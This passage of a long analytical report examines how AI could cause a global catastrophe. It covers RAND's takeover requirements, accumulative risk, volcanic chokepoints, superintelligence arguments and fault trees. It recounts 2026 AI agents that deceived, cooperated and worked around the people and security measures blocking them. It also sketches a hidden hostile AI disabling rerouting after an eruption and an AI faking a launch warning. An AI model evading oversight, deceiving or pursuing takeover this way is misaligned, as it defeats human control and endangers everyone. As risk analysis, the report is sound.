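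Her "50%" describes how the agents behaved, including how many cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived, not how powerful they were. The later steps would happen only if the company missed the intrusion for months or years while handing over more of its work, and governments then did the same. That is possible, but the July attack is evidence mainly for the early steps.

RAND researchers have proposed that people could build practical safeguards that would hold even against a superintelligence, though *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* notes that this is still a hypothesis. Governments are poorly placed to notice a takeover early. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear agreement on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to look for.

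### If the aim is not extinction

Most of RAND's requirements become weaker or disappear if the result is a global catastrophe instead of extinction, or if nobody intended it.

| RAND's requirement | Deliberate catastrophe | Side effect of another goal | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Any aim that calls for mass harm, including a human's | No harmful aim needed | Not needed |
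| Control of physical systems | Needed, or influence over someone who has it | Needed, perhaps with the owner's permission | Needed, but ordinary access may be enough |
| Human help and concealment | Needed only until people can no longer stop the harm | Not needed if people tolerate the activity | Not needed |
| Running without people | Not needed if enough people survive to maintain the AI | Needed only if the harm would stop without the AI | Not needed |

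To start a nuclear war with a false warning of attack, an AI would need to fool people for less than an hour, and it would not have to survive the war. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, RAND treated deceiving the people who can order a launch and gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, though it ruled them out as causes of extinction.

Vermeer's statement that none of his scenarios could happen by accident is also about extinction. But an AI adviser using only the access its owners had given it could help start a nuclear war by mistake, and perhaps cause a global catastrophe that way.

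The one thing an AI would always need is control of physical systems or influence over the people who control them. Governments and companies can limit this more easily than the other requirements, by deciding what they connect AI to. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

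An accident would be easier to stop than an attack of the same size, because a faulty control system does not invent new identities when someone rejects its work or try again somewhere else. The agents of 2026 did not fit neatly into either category. They had no apparent wish to cause harm, but when people or security measures blocked them, some looked for ways around them.

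## Smaller failures that add up

Many small failures, spread over years and across countries, could leave societies unable to cope with a shock they would once have survived. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this an accumulative catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely capable AI causes a sudden, overwhelming event. The usual example is a superintelligence told to make paperclips that takes over the world's factories and power stations to make as many as it can. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage, mostly in the part of society where people use them. Damage in one part worsens damage in the others, until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse.

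Most other indirect routes depend on something already close to failure, such as a strained fault or a nuclear arsenal on alert. Here, AI would mainly bring society closer to failure, and the final trigger could come from anywhere. No AI would need to plan or intend harm.

Kasirzadeh is mainly concerned with extinction or a collapse with no recovery, both worse than the death of a tenth of humanity. She also allows for a weaker version of her claim about lesser catastrophes.

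### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms that build up beforehand. She does not explain how each harm would hamper an emergency response, so the likely effects in the last column of this table are this report's suggestions.

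| Harm | The situation in 2040 | Likely effect in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fake videos and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | People ignore true warnings |
| Insecurity | Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and people cannot tell real messages from forgeries | Repair crews are already stretched and cannot be sure who is giving them orders |
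| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do | People avoid the authorities |
| Economic destabilisation | Nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs | Households have no savings, and the blocs do not lend each other equipment |
| Rights infringement | People censor themselves because they expect AI to be monitoring them | Fewer people speak up about problems early |

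The crisis begins when AI-driven cyberattacks hit power grids on three continents at the same time. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that it is hard to restore order. Previously minor faults in the AI systems that support health care and communications become serious. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

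The opening attack is a weak point in the story because it is not a modest shock. Blackouts across three continents would be far larger than any a cyberattack has caused, and if they lasted for months, they could kill huge numbers of people even in a healthy society. An outage that countries have already survived would have tested the idea better.

The story is more convincing about recovery. Engineers can restart an undamaged grid whether or not the public trusts them. But after several weeks without power, they would need people to accept rationing and other countries to send fuel and transformers. Distrust and a divided world economy would make both less likely. Most of the deaths, however, would probably come from the wars, especially if one became nuclear. Kasirzadeh says little about why the wars would spread, citing only desperation and opportunism.

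### Hazards that could escalate

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations, have catalogued 302 hazards. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, surveyed experts about which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and identified ten:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
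- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
- radiation agents
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

The experts pointed out that the catalogue omitted AI and climate change, which Stauffer and colleagues describe as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. For example, AI might help someone design a pathogen, or make a decision that worsens a conflict between states.

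The figure of ten in 302 is less reliable than it sounds because it is based on how many experts agreed. All 26 experts who answered about armed conflict thought it could escalate, so it scored 100 percent. Flash floods scored 49 percent, with 38 experts saying yes and 39 saying no. A hazard needed only five responses to count. Algal blooms made the list, though it is hard to see how they could kill a tenth of humanity.

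According to Stauffer and colleagues, these hazards share a tendency to overwhelm the people and institutions that normally respond, and to erode the trust and cooperation that a response requires. Hurricane Katrina, a regional disaster, overwhelmed local, state and federal authorities in the United States in 2005 and killed more than 1,200 people. In Kasirzadeh's story, AI has done much of this damage to institutions and trust before the emergency begins.

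### Moderate eruptions in busy places

Volcanic gases are on the list because of very large eruptions. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argue that much smaller eruptions could also have global effects, because shipping lanes, air routes and undersea cables now converge near active volcanoes.

Volcanologists rank eruptions on an explosivity index, where each step up usually means about ten times as much erupted material. Super-eruptions score 8, but Mani and colleagues focus on eruptions that score 3 to 6. Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland scored only 4 in 2010, but its ash closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. Mount Pinatubo scored 6 in 1991 and cost about $740 million in 2021 prices. Eyjafjallajökull's eruption was a hundredth of the size but did several times as much economic damage because it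 happened upwind of some of the world's busiest airports.

Mani and colleagues identify seven such "pinch points". They include the Strait of Malacca, which carries about 40 percent of world trade, and northern Taiwan, where ash could disrupt the company that makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced computer chips. Another is the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where at least 17 undersea cables run. In 2006 an earthquake near there set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables. Hong Kong lost up to 80 percent of its communications capacity, and the repairs took 11 ships 49 days.

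These are mostly financial losses. The highest estimate Mani and colleagues cite is a worldwide loss of up to $7.63 trillion over five years, from an eruption of Mount Rainier, near Seattle, that scores 6. The world economy now produces more than $100 trillion a year, so that is about 1.5 percent of its output over the period. A loss that large would be painful but nowhere near enough to kill a tenth of humanity.

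AI could make such an eruption much worse even if nobody triggered it. After an eruption, airlines, shipping companies and network operators reroute traffic around the damage. If they relied on AI to do this and it failed, food, medicine and spare parts might stop moving even where routes were still open.

This would rarely happen by pure coincidence. Suppose that an eruption disrupts a hub for a month once every 20 years, and that the AI systems fail for a week once every ten years. If the two are unrelated:

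overlaps per year ≈ 0.05 × 0.1 × (37 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.0005

An eruption and a failure would overlap by chance about once every 2,000 years. But an eruption could cause the failure, by cutting cables that the AI depends on or by producing traffic unlike anything in its training data. Or a hostile AI that had already broken into the systems could wait for an eruption and then disable them. If every eruption came with a failure, overlaps would happen once every 20 years, a hundred times as often.

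A hostile AI would have to stay hidden while it waited, perhaps for decades. Staff could also reroute ships by hand, and most ships could sail around a closed strait. Even a successful attack would probably have to stop grain shipments for months to cause mass starvation. The volcanologist Cassidy considers the risk of extinction from eruptions extremely low, but only if they happen on their own. The same caveat applies to the risk of a global catastrophe, because a moderate eruption could do far more harm to countries still recovering from something else.

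### When shocks overlap

If major shocks arrive at random and independently of each other, the chance of a second one before a society has recovered from the first is:

chance of overlap = 1 − e^(−shocks per year × years to recover)

The figures below are illustrative. At 0.05 shocks a year, a shock occurs on average every 20 years, and at 0.2 a year, every five years.

| Shocks per year | Years to recover | Chance of a second shock before recovery |
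|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 63% |

The difference becomes far greater over a run of shocks. Suppose each new shock means the recovery has to start over. In the safest case in the table, about one shock in 12,000 would begin a run of five or more with no full recovery in between, compared with about one in six in the most dangerous case.

AI could affect both numbers. Cyberattacks and software faults would make shocks more frequent, while companies that had replaced experienced staff with AI would take longer to recover. But AI could help by forecasting storms or finding faults more quickly. Some shocks would also be linked. A long blackout would delay recovery from everything else, and if a war grounded the aircraft that maintain a sunlight-reflecting haze, termination shock would follow.

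Overlapping shocks need not cause a catastrophe. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while much of the world was still recovering from Covid-19. Food and fuel prices rose sharply, but the war and the pandemic together killed far less than a tenth of humanity. The formula shows how quickly the margin for recovery can shrink, but not how many overlapping shocks it would take to kill 800 million people.

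### Learning and resistance

The most important objection is that people learn from disasters and resist changes that hurt them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI replaces them, for the same reason. In his view, both accounts show societies moving towards disaster with no serious opposition.

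Jedlička notes that workers have resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also expects AI to affect countries at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. That would make a simultaneous worldwide decline less likely, and some countries could learn from the mistakes of others.

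Learning would greatly change the overlap calculation. If societies halved their recovery time after each shock, the chance of a run of five in the most dangerous case would fall from one in six to about one in 155. If accumulated damage instead doubled the recovery time after each shock, the chance in the safest case would rise from one in 12,000 to about one in 320.

Jedlička's criticism of Kasirzadeh is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way and argues that they become harder as damage builds up. She also answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the modern world is much more connected. Covid-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become global, but also how quickly help can spread, since scientists developed vaccines within a year. Her argument is strongest for a crisis that hits every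 major country at once, because nobody would be left to send help.

Resistance would not necessarily make the world safer either. Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause violent conflict, which would add another shock. He also warns against survivorship bias, which here means judging the danger only by cases that people survived. Societies have often corrected themselves in time, but that does not guarantee they would do so with an AI more intelligent than people.

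### Could anyone show that it was wrong?

It is hard to disprove an account in which almost any harm adds to the danger and collapse could come at any time. Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that the effects are too complex to track or predict, and replies that recognising the complexity shows researchers what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that would watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The network would help to collect evidence, but the proposal is not itself evidence for the account.

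*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why evidence of slow harms is hard to get. No single event draws attention to them, and their causes are difficult to separate. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the loneliness, or loneliness may be why the person uses it. Researchers must also decide what to measure and for how long.

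Li and colleagues rightly argue that these difficulties are not evidence that the risk is absent. They also acknowledge that the difficulties are not evidence that it exists, and say that researchers must name a specific harm and test whether AI use contributes to it.

Researchers could test part of Kasirzadeh's account by measuring recovery times. If she is right, power companies, hospitals and ports that rely heavily on AI should generally take longer to recover from similar failures than those that don't. If recovery times stayed the same or fell for a decade or two as AI spread, that would count strongly against her account. It would not rule out a sudden collapse at a threshold no society had yet reached, and that part of the theory may be impossible to test safely.

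### Is AI different from other technologies?

The account could also describe electricity, the internet or global finance, all of which made societies more dependent on systems that can fail. Kasirzadeh compares AI to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate. People also usually want the technology that causes the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that because AI that replaces human workers is so useful, governments would mostly have to manage the consequences rather than prevent its development.

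Smaller failures could add up because AI could affect many sectors at once and connect sectors that used to be separate. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives the example of farming, where AI may raise yields but also expose food supplies to cyberattacks and accidents that spread from one system to another.

Electricity shares some of these features, so the difference is one of degree. It also depends on choices people have not yet made. If farms, ports and power companies all rely on a few AI models and lose the staff who could work without them, one fault could both cause the shock and delay the recovery.

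## The argument that a superintelligence would use means nobody can foresee

Researchers can look for weak points only in routes that somebody has already thought of. Some writers on AI are therefore not reassured by the obstacles to triggering an eruption or a worldwide blackout. They argue that a superintelligence would find a better plan, one that people are not clever enough to foresee.

### What its supporters claim

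Eliezer Yudkowsky named the central idea after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. Vinge's editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

In *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky explains the idea with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making them. Its programmers played far worse, so they could not have predicted them all, but they knew it would try to win. As a chess program improves, people become less sure of its next move and more confident that it will win.

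Yudkowsky adds a thought experiment. Suppose you guess how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your guesses. On any single turn, you assign the same probabilities to both machines' moves, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a good move for reasons you missed if Deep Blue does.

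*Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the website Arbital, where Yudkowsky published much of this work, describes a more extreme case. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might think of running river water through it. That person would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because the machine depends on facts about pressure and temperature that nobody knew then. In the article's terms, an agent is "strongly" uncontainable if it can win in ways that people could not recognise as successful even if they saw the plan.

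The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued since 2019 that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes their prediction that people would lose control of superhuman AI as the "one easy call" about a future that is otherwise hard to foresee.

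The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence would search more plans than people can, and judge them better.
2. The real world offers far more plans than people could ever list.
3. People can predict that a much stronger planner will reach its goal without predicting how.
4. Therefore, people's failure to name a workable route to catastrophe is no evidence that they are safe.

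### Searching a world whose rules are only partly known

The first two premises are true of many problems, but the advantage they give an AI varies. In tic-tac-toe it is zero, because a person who knows the basic strategy can always draw. Chess leaves far more room for skill, but its rules are fixed and fully known, so a chess program can play millions of practice games against itself under the same rules as a real game.

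An AI planning something in the physical world would have to work from an incomplete model of it. The engineers at Pohang did not know about the fault beneath their well, and they could not have found it by reasoning without measurements. A plan that depended on 20 experiments, each lasting a month and designed around the result of the one before, would also take at least 20 months, however fast the AI could think.

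A superintelligence would probably need fewer experiments than people do, since it could learn more from each one and from everything already published. But the plans that need the least testing rely on well-established facts, and people have the best chance of foreseeing those plans. A plan based on an unknown effect would be harder to foresee, but the AI would have to discover the effect and then check that it works on a large scale. That would take materials and time, and someone might notice.

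Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the claim to people predicting without a machine's help. The owners of a chess program can run a copy to see what it would play. People could similarly test copies of an AI, although a capable AI might recognise a test and behave differently.

### Chess without a queen

Both players in an ordinary chess game start with the same pieces, but an AI in conflict with humanity might start with no army or factories, running on computers its opponents could switch off. Chess players can study such mismatches through games at "odds", in which the stronger player starts without some pieces.

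In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), a LessWrong post, an amateur reported beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in nine games out of ten when it started without its queen. The amateur concluded that a side with enough resources can defeat a much more intelligent opponent. Commenters pointed out that Stockfish assumes its opponent will play perfectly, so it doesn't set traps for a weak one. Several expected a program trained to exploit human mistakes to do much better.

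They were right. Developers took another program, Leela Chess Zero, and trained versions of it to play with pieces missing against software that imitates human players. In 2024 one of these versions played 18 games without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It won 14, drew two and lost two, according to *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs these versions on his home computers. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, then lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook.

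Humans do much better against Leela when they have more time. In November 2025 Leela played a group of Israeli players who had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at its usual fast pace. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares Leela's results there at rook odds with its results in three-minute games against some of the world's best players.

| | Mostly three-minute games | 90-minute games |
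|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly young players, up to international master |
| Opponents' average rating | 2714 | 2166 |
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Leela's performance rating at these odds | 2909 | 2321 |

The performance rating is the rating of a player who would expect the same results without a handicap. Leela's was nearly 600 points lower with the extra time, and a player rated 600 points above an opponent can normally expect to score about 97 percent. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would now be an even match for an international master at rook odds and for a strong grandmaster at knight odds.

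Even with 90 minutes, the humans had to play extremely well to win. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish. Leela kept the positions complicated and waited for mistakes.

A large enough handicap does defeat Leela. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead when Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed at roughly three minutes a game before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of Leela's online games, had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess and describes beating Leela within ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, Leela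 had few ways to create complications.

The online records probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning regularly stop playing or choose a harder handicap, and that people play too fast because Leela does. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because the players were competing for prize money, though only 31 of those games were at rook odds.

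So the third premise should be that a much stronger planner will probably win if its disadvantage isn't too large for the time available and the problem leaves enough room for skill. Nobody knows what real-world disadvantage, such as a lack of power stations, would be equivalent to playing without a rook, so the chess results can't show how large a disadvantage an AI could overcome against humanity.

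They do suggest where its skill would matter most. An officer with minutes to judge a missile warning is in a position rather like a blitz player's, whereas governments would have decades to respond to an AI that was filling the atmosphere with greenhouse gases. But chess players take turns, while a fast AI could act many times before its opponents responded once. It could also make allies, hide, or behave well until it had gathered enough resources to win, none of which a chess program can do.

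People know that a chess champion will beat an amateur because champions have done so in countless recorded games, but there is no such record for superintelligence against humanity. Supporters of the argument can point to what humans have done to other animals. That comparison is relevant, but no other animal could monitor humans, test copies of them or cut off their electricity, as people might be able to do with an AI.

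### Unexpected means that AI has already found

The best-known example comes from Go. In March 2016, some commentators at first thought DeepMind's program AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 37 of its second game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play that move at about one in 10,000, and it won the game. Two games later, Lee won with a move that AlphaGo had considered about as unlikely.

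Lee's move shows that a weaker player can also surprise a stronger one. Arbital similarly argues that an AI less capable than people overall can still surprise them by searching among options they rarely consider. A surprising method is therefore evidence of superior planning only if it also works better than the methods people expected.

Many of the surprises in training were loopholes. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players also scored points by hitting targets. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Simulated creatures have also evolved to exploit errors in the software that calculates their movements. A plan that relied on such an error would fail in the physical world, where the error doesn't exist.

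A few cases involved real physics. In 2002 two British researchers, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, used automated trial and error to design an electronic circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One of the resulting circuits was instead a kind of radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. The process had found a physical effect that its designers had overlooked, which is a small version of what supporters of the argument have in mind.

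But the process tested real circuits, and could discard a failure and immediately try another. An AI could do the same with software, small devices and perhaps chemicals in an automated laboratory, but it could not test a super-eruption or a nuclear war in this way. The examples are therefore good evidence that AI will find unexpected ways to get past a computer's defences, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, but much weaker evidence about large physical effects that nobody can easily test.

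### What a failed search can show

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. When people search seriously for a route to catastrophe and fail to find one, their failure is at least some evidence that no such route exists. How much depends on how likely they were to find one if it did:

chance that a route exists after a failed search = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *ps*)

Here *p* is the chance you gave before the search and *s* is the chance that the search would have found a route if there was one. Suppose *p* is 50 percent.

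| Chance that the search would find an existing route | Chance that one exists after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% |

RAND looked for a conclusive extinction scenario and didn't find one. A failed search is some evidence against such scenarios unless it had no chance of success. A search might have no chance of finding strategies that depend on unknown physics, but it could find ones that rely on hacking, persuasion or familiar machinery, which people are fairly good at imagining. RAND's result should therefore reassure people a little, but not much, since the researchers examined only three technologies.

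Critics also object that no observation could refute the argument. If people block one route, a supporter can say that the AI will find another. If advanced AI causes no disaster for ten years, the supporter can say that it is not yet clever enough, or is waiting to act. But waiting for a decisive test is not an acceptable answer. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a space agency can pay for a second attempt after a failed landing, but nobody could retry after permanently losing control of an AI.

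Researchers could test weaker versions of the claim, though. Experts could list every way they think an AI might get past a set of restrictions, and researchers could then let the AI try. If more capable models succeeded more often by methods missing from the list, that would support the first two premises, but if the lists stayed nearly complete as models improved, that would count against those premises. The results might differ between fields such as hacking and laboratory chemistry, which would show where human foresight is least reliable.

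### Could the same argument prove anything?

An appeal to unknown means can seem to support almost any prediction. Someone could claim that a superintelligence would find an unforeseeable way to end war, protect everyone from disease or stop every hostile AI. Being unable to think of a method would not disprove the claim.

Supporters can answer that they are predicting that the AI will achieve its goals, whatever they are, just as people predict that Deep Blue will win. This is a fair answer, but the argument then supports a prediction of catastrophe only if the AI has a goal that leads to catastrophe and no equally capable opponent. Both claims need separate evidence.

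Known physical laws also limit plans that nobody has thought of. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Chemists know enough about why chemical reactions cannot change one element into another to expect even a superintelligence to fail. The page also gives a weaker argument, from astronomy, against faster-than-light travel. If some undiscovered technology allowed it, it would be harder to explain why no alien civilisation has reached the Earth.

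An engineer who had never seen an air conditioner could still calculate the minimum power that any cooling machine needs. Moving heat at a rate of 1,000 watts from a room at 25°C to outside air at 35°C takes at least 34 watts, whatever the machine's design. Similarly, nobody has to know an AI's plan to conclude that it couldn't supply the energy for a super-eruption.

A supporter might reply that people today are probably wrong about physics, as people in every earlier century were. There may well be undiscovered laws, but any new theory has to agree with the experiments that the old one already explained. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, for example, but both predict almost the same motion for a falling apple. Conservation of energy has survived a very large number of experiments, and a new theory would have to agree with those results too.

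Physical laws can rule out whole classes of unknown plans, but nowhere near all of them. They are least reassuring about plans that need very little energy. For example, sending a false warning takes almost no energy, and no physical law prevents a president from believing it. Chaos does not rule out such plans either, if the AI can keep correcting them.

### Barak and Edelman on long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI would gain little from very elaborate long-term strategies. They accept that AI may far surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, where someone can judge the result fairly soon. But when someone runs a company or a country for a decade, so many people and accidents affect the outcome that even an excellent forecaster does little better than someone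 using simple rules.

Barak and Edelman therefore think the important contest would be between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AI systems built for short-term tasks. Those people would already have superhuman engineers and security specialists, so the hostile AI's only advantage would be its long-term planning. They compare this to two companies with equally good AI engineers, one run by a human and the other by an AI, and doubt that the AI-run company would always win.

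As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests of mental ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, but the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as doctors. If long-term leadership depended mostly on information processing, Barak and Edelman would expect top executives to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

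The Swedish figures show that other qualities matter when boards choose a human leader. They are poor evidence about an AI, which would differ from any executive by much more than a few standard deviations. It could also run thousands of copies of itself, work without sleep and read every document in a company, which are abilities the army's tests did not measure.

Barak and Edelman also argue that AI is hard to train for long plans. If each step had a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step plan would succeed about 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step plan about 0.004 percent. A system rewarded only at the end of the longer plan would have almost nothing to learn from. In chess, a system can return to an earlier position and try again, but it cannot do that in the real world.

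Developments since 2022 have weakened this part of Barak and Edelman's case. They wrote that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it to train agents for long computer tasks that can be restarted. A planner can also break a long project into shorter pieces and learn from each one. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were active for less than a week, so they provide little evidence about plans that last for years.

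They were also sceptical that a superintelligence could manipulate people, arguing that humans' greater intelligence does not help them much in getting a dog to give up its bone. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count against that view, though the effect faded, which fits the idea that AI's advantage is greatest over short periods.

One reader of the essay objects that an AI needs only one successful long-term strategy, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. The objection goes too far, since they claim only that long-term planning gives AI no great advantage. But it does show why their argument cannot guarantee safety. A hostile AI could use a fairly short plan, and Barak and Edelman agree that AI will be strongest at short tasks.

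The idea that people will have AI on their side is more persuasive. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program found that KataGo misjudged certain large circular groups of stones. The following year an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned to exploit this weakness and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. People may be able to find weaknesses in a stronger AI in the same way, if they can test it as often as they like before it can do any harm.

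Barak and Edelman add that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Defenders might therefore recognise a dangerous plan they could not have invented, particularly if another AI explained it to them. This would fail against a strongly uncontainable agent, because its plans would make no sense to people who didn't know the relevant facts.

### If ordinary means are enough

Holden Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes that AI could win through sheer numbers does not depend on plans that nobody could foresee. He assumes that the first AI able to do nearly everything a person can do from a remote computer takes far more computing power to train than to run. On the estimates he uses, its owner could run several hundred million copies for a year on the computing power used to train it. That number equals 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money,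 rent property, recruit human allies and build weapons, all of which people already know how to do.

Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. He replies that this balance would not help if the AI systems worked together toward goals that conflicted with people's. The important comparison would then be between the total strength of the AI systems and that of humanity.

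This answers a critic who relies on people's AI assistants always taking their side, but it assumes that the assistants would cooperate with the attackers. Karnofsky openly adopts that assumption to see what would follow. The agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face attack all came from one developer, and there is much less evidence that rival companies' systems would work together. Those companies have trained their systems for different purposes and can set them to watch each other.

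If Karnofsky is right, showing that AI is dangerous does not require the argument about unforeseeable means. His version is also easier to examine, because investigators can look for stolen money, rented servers and secret factories. If he is wrong about ordinary means, the case that AI would defeat humanity has to rely much more on plans that nobody can describe. Lawfare similarly judges that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not settle, and perhaps cannot settle, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

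### "Some route" and "this route"

The argument is a good reason not to treat a list of failed scenarios as proof of safety, since an AI might use a route that isn't on the list. It is also a reason to prefer precautions that work whatever the plan is, such as limiting which machines an AI can control.

This argument gives almost no support to any particular scenario. If there were a 30 percent chance that a hostile superintelligence would find some route to a global catastrophe, and it would use exactly one of 100 equally likely routes, each route would have only a 0.3 percent chance. In practice the routes are far from equally likely, and judging which are more likely requires evidence about each, including how much energy it needs and how people would respond.

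A triggered eruption does badly by that standard, and the argument itself gives a reason to expect an AI to choose something else. A superintelligence able to compare many more plans than people can would be unlikely to choose one whose main difficulties geologists already understand, unless it knew something about volcanoes that they don't. Anyone who thinks it might would have to suggest what that could be, because saying "a superintelligence would find a way" does not explain how Yellowstone's mostly solid magma could become ready to erupt.

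## How the risk is estimated and which routes are watched

Analysts have tried several ways of estimating how likely each route is. Fault trees break a disaster down into the failures it would require. Structured scenarios describe a disaster in enough detail for specialists to estimate its cost. Forecasters simply state a probability. Nearly all the widely quoted figures for AI catastrophe are forecasts.

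### Fault trees

An engineer draws a fault tree from the top down, starting with the accident and branching into the events that could cause it. Everything below an AND gate has to happen, but any one event below an OR gate is enough. If the events are independent:

AND gate: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ …

OR gate: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) …

The analyst supplies a probability for each event at the bottom of the fault tree and uses these to calculate the probability of the accident at the top. The tree also shows which failures contribute most to that probability.

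Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for a superintelligence that seizes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Somebody builds the AI that starts the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
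- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Some conditions branch through several levels. For example, Barrett and Baum list three approaches to making the goals safe, five ways each could fail and two stages at which the failure could happen, which makes 30 entries. They add boxes marked "other" for failures nobody has listed. Where they could not tell whether a disaster needs every failure in a group or just one, they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". They gave no probabilities because they thought many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

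This tree isn't detailed enough to distinguish between indirect routes. In it, catastrophe follows when an AI has overwhelming power and unsafe goals, so a triggered eruption and a provoked nuclear war would both fall in the same box at the top. It also leaves out any AI short of superintelligence, including one that misreads a radar signal. An analyst could add branches for these cases. Barrett and Baum had already helped to model nuclear war in 2013, and engineers have used fault trees for nuclear power stations for decades.

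The power stations also provide a rare test of the method. In 1975 an American study used fault trees to estimate that a reactor of the types it examined would melt down about once every 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for nearly 15,000 years in total, and at least five large ones had melted down, or about one every 3,000 years. The comparison is rough, because the study examined only two American reactors and one of the five, at Chernobyl, was of a very different type. But three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled generators that were supposed to back each other up. A fault tree that treats such failures as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of an accident.

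### Scenarios with a price

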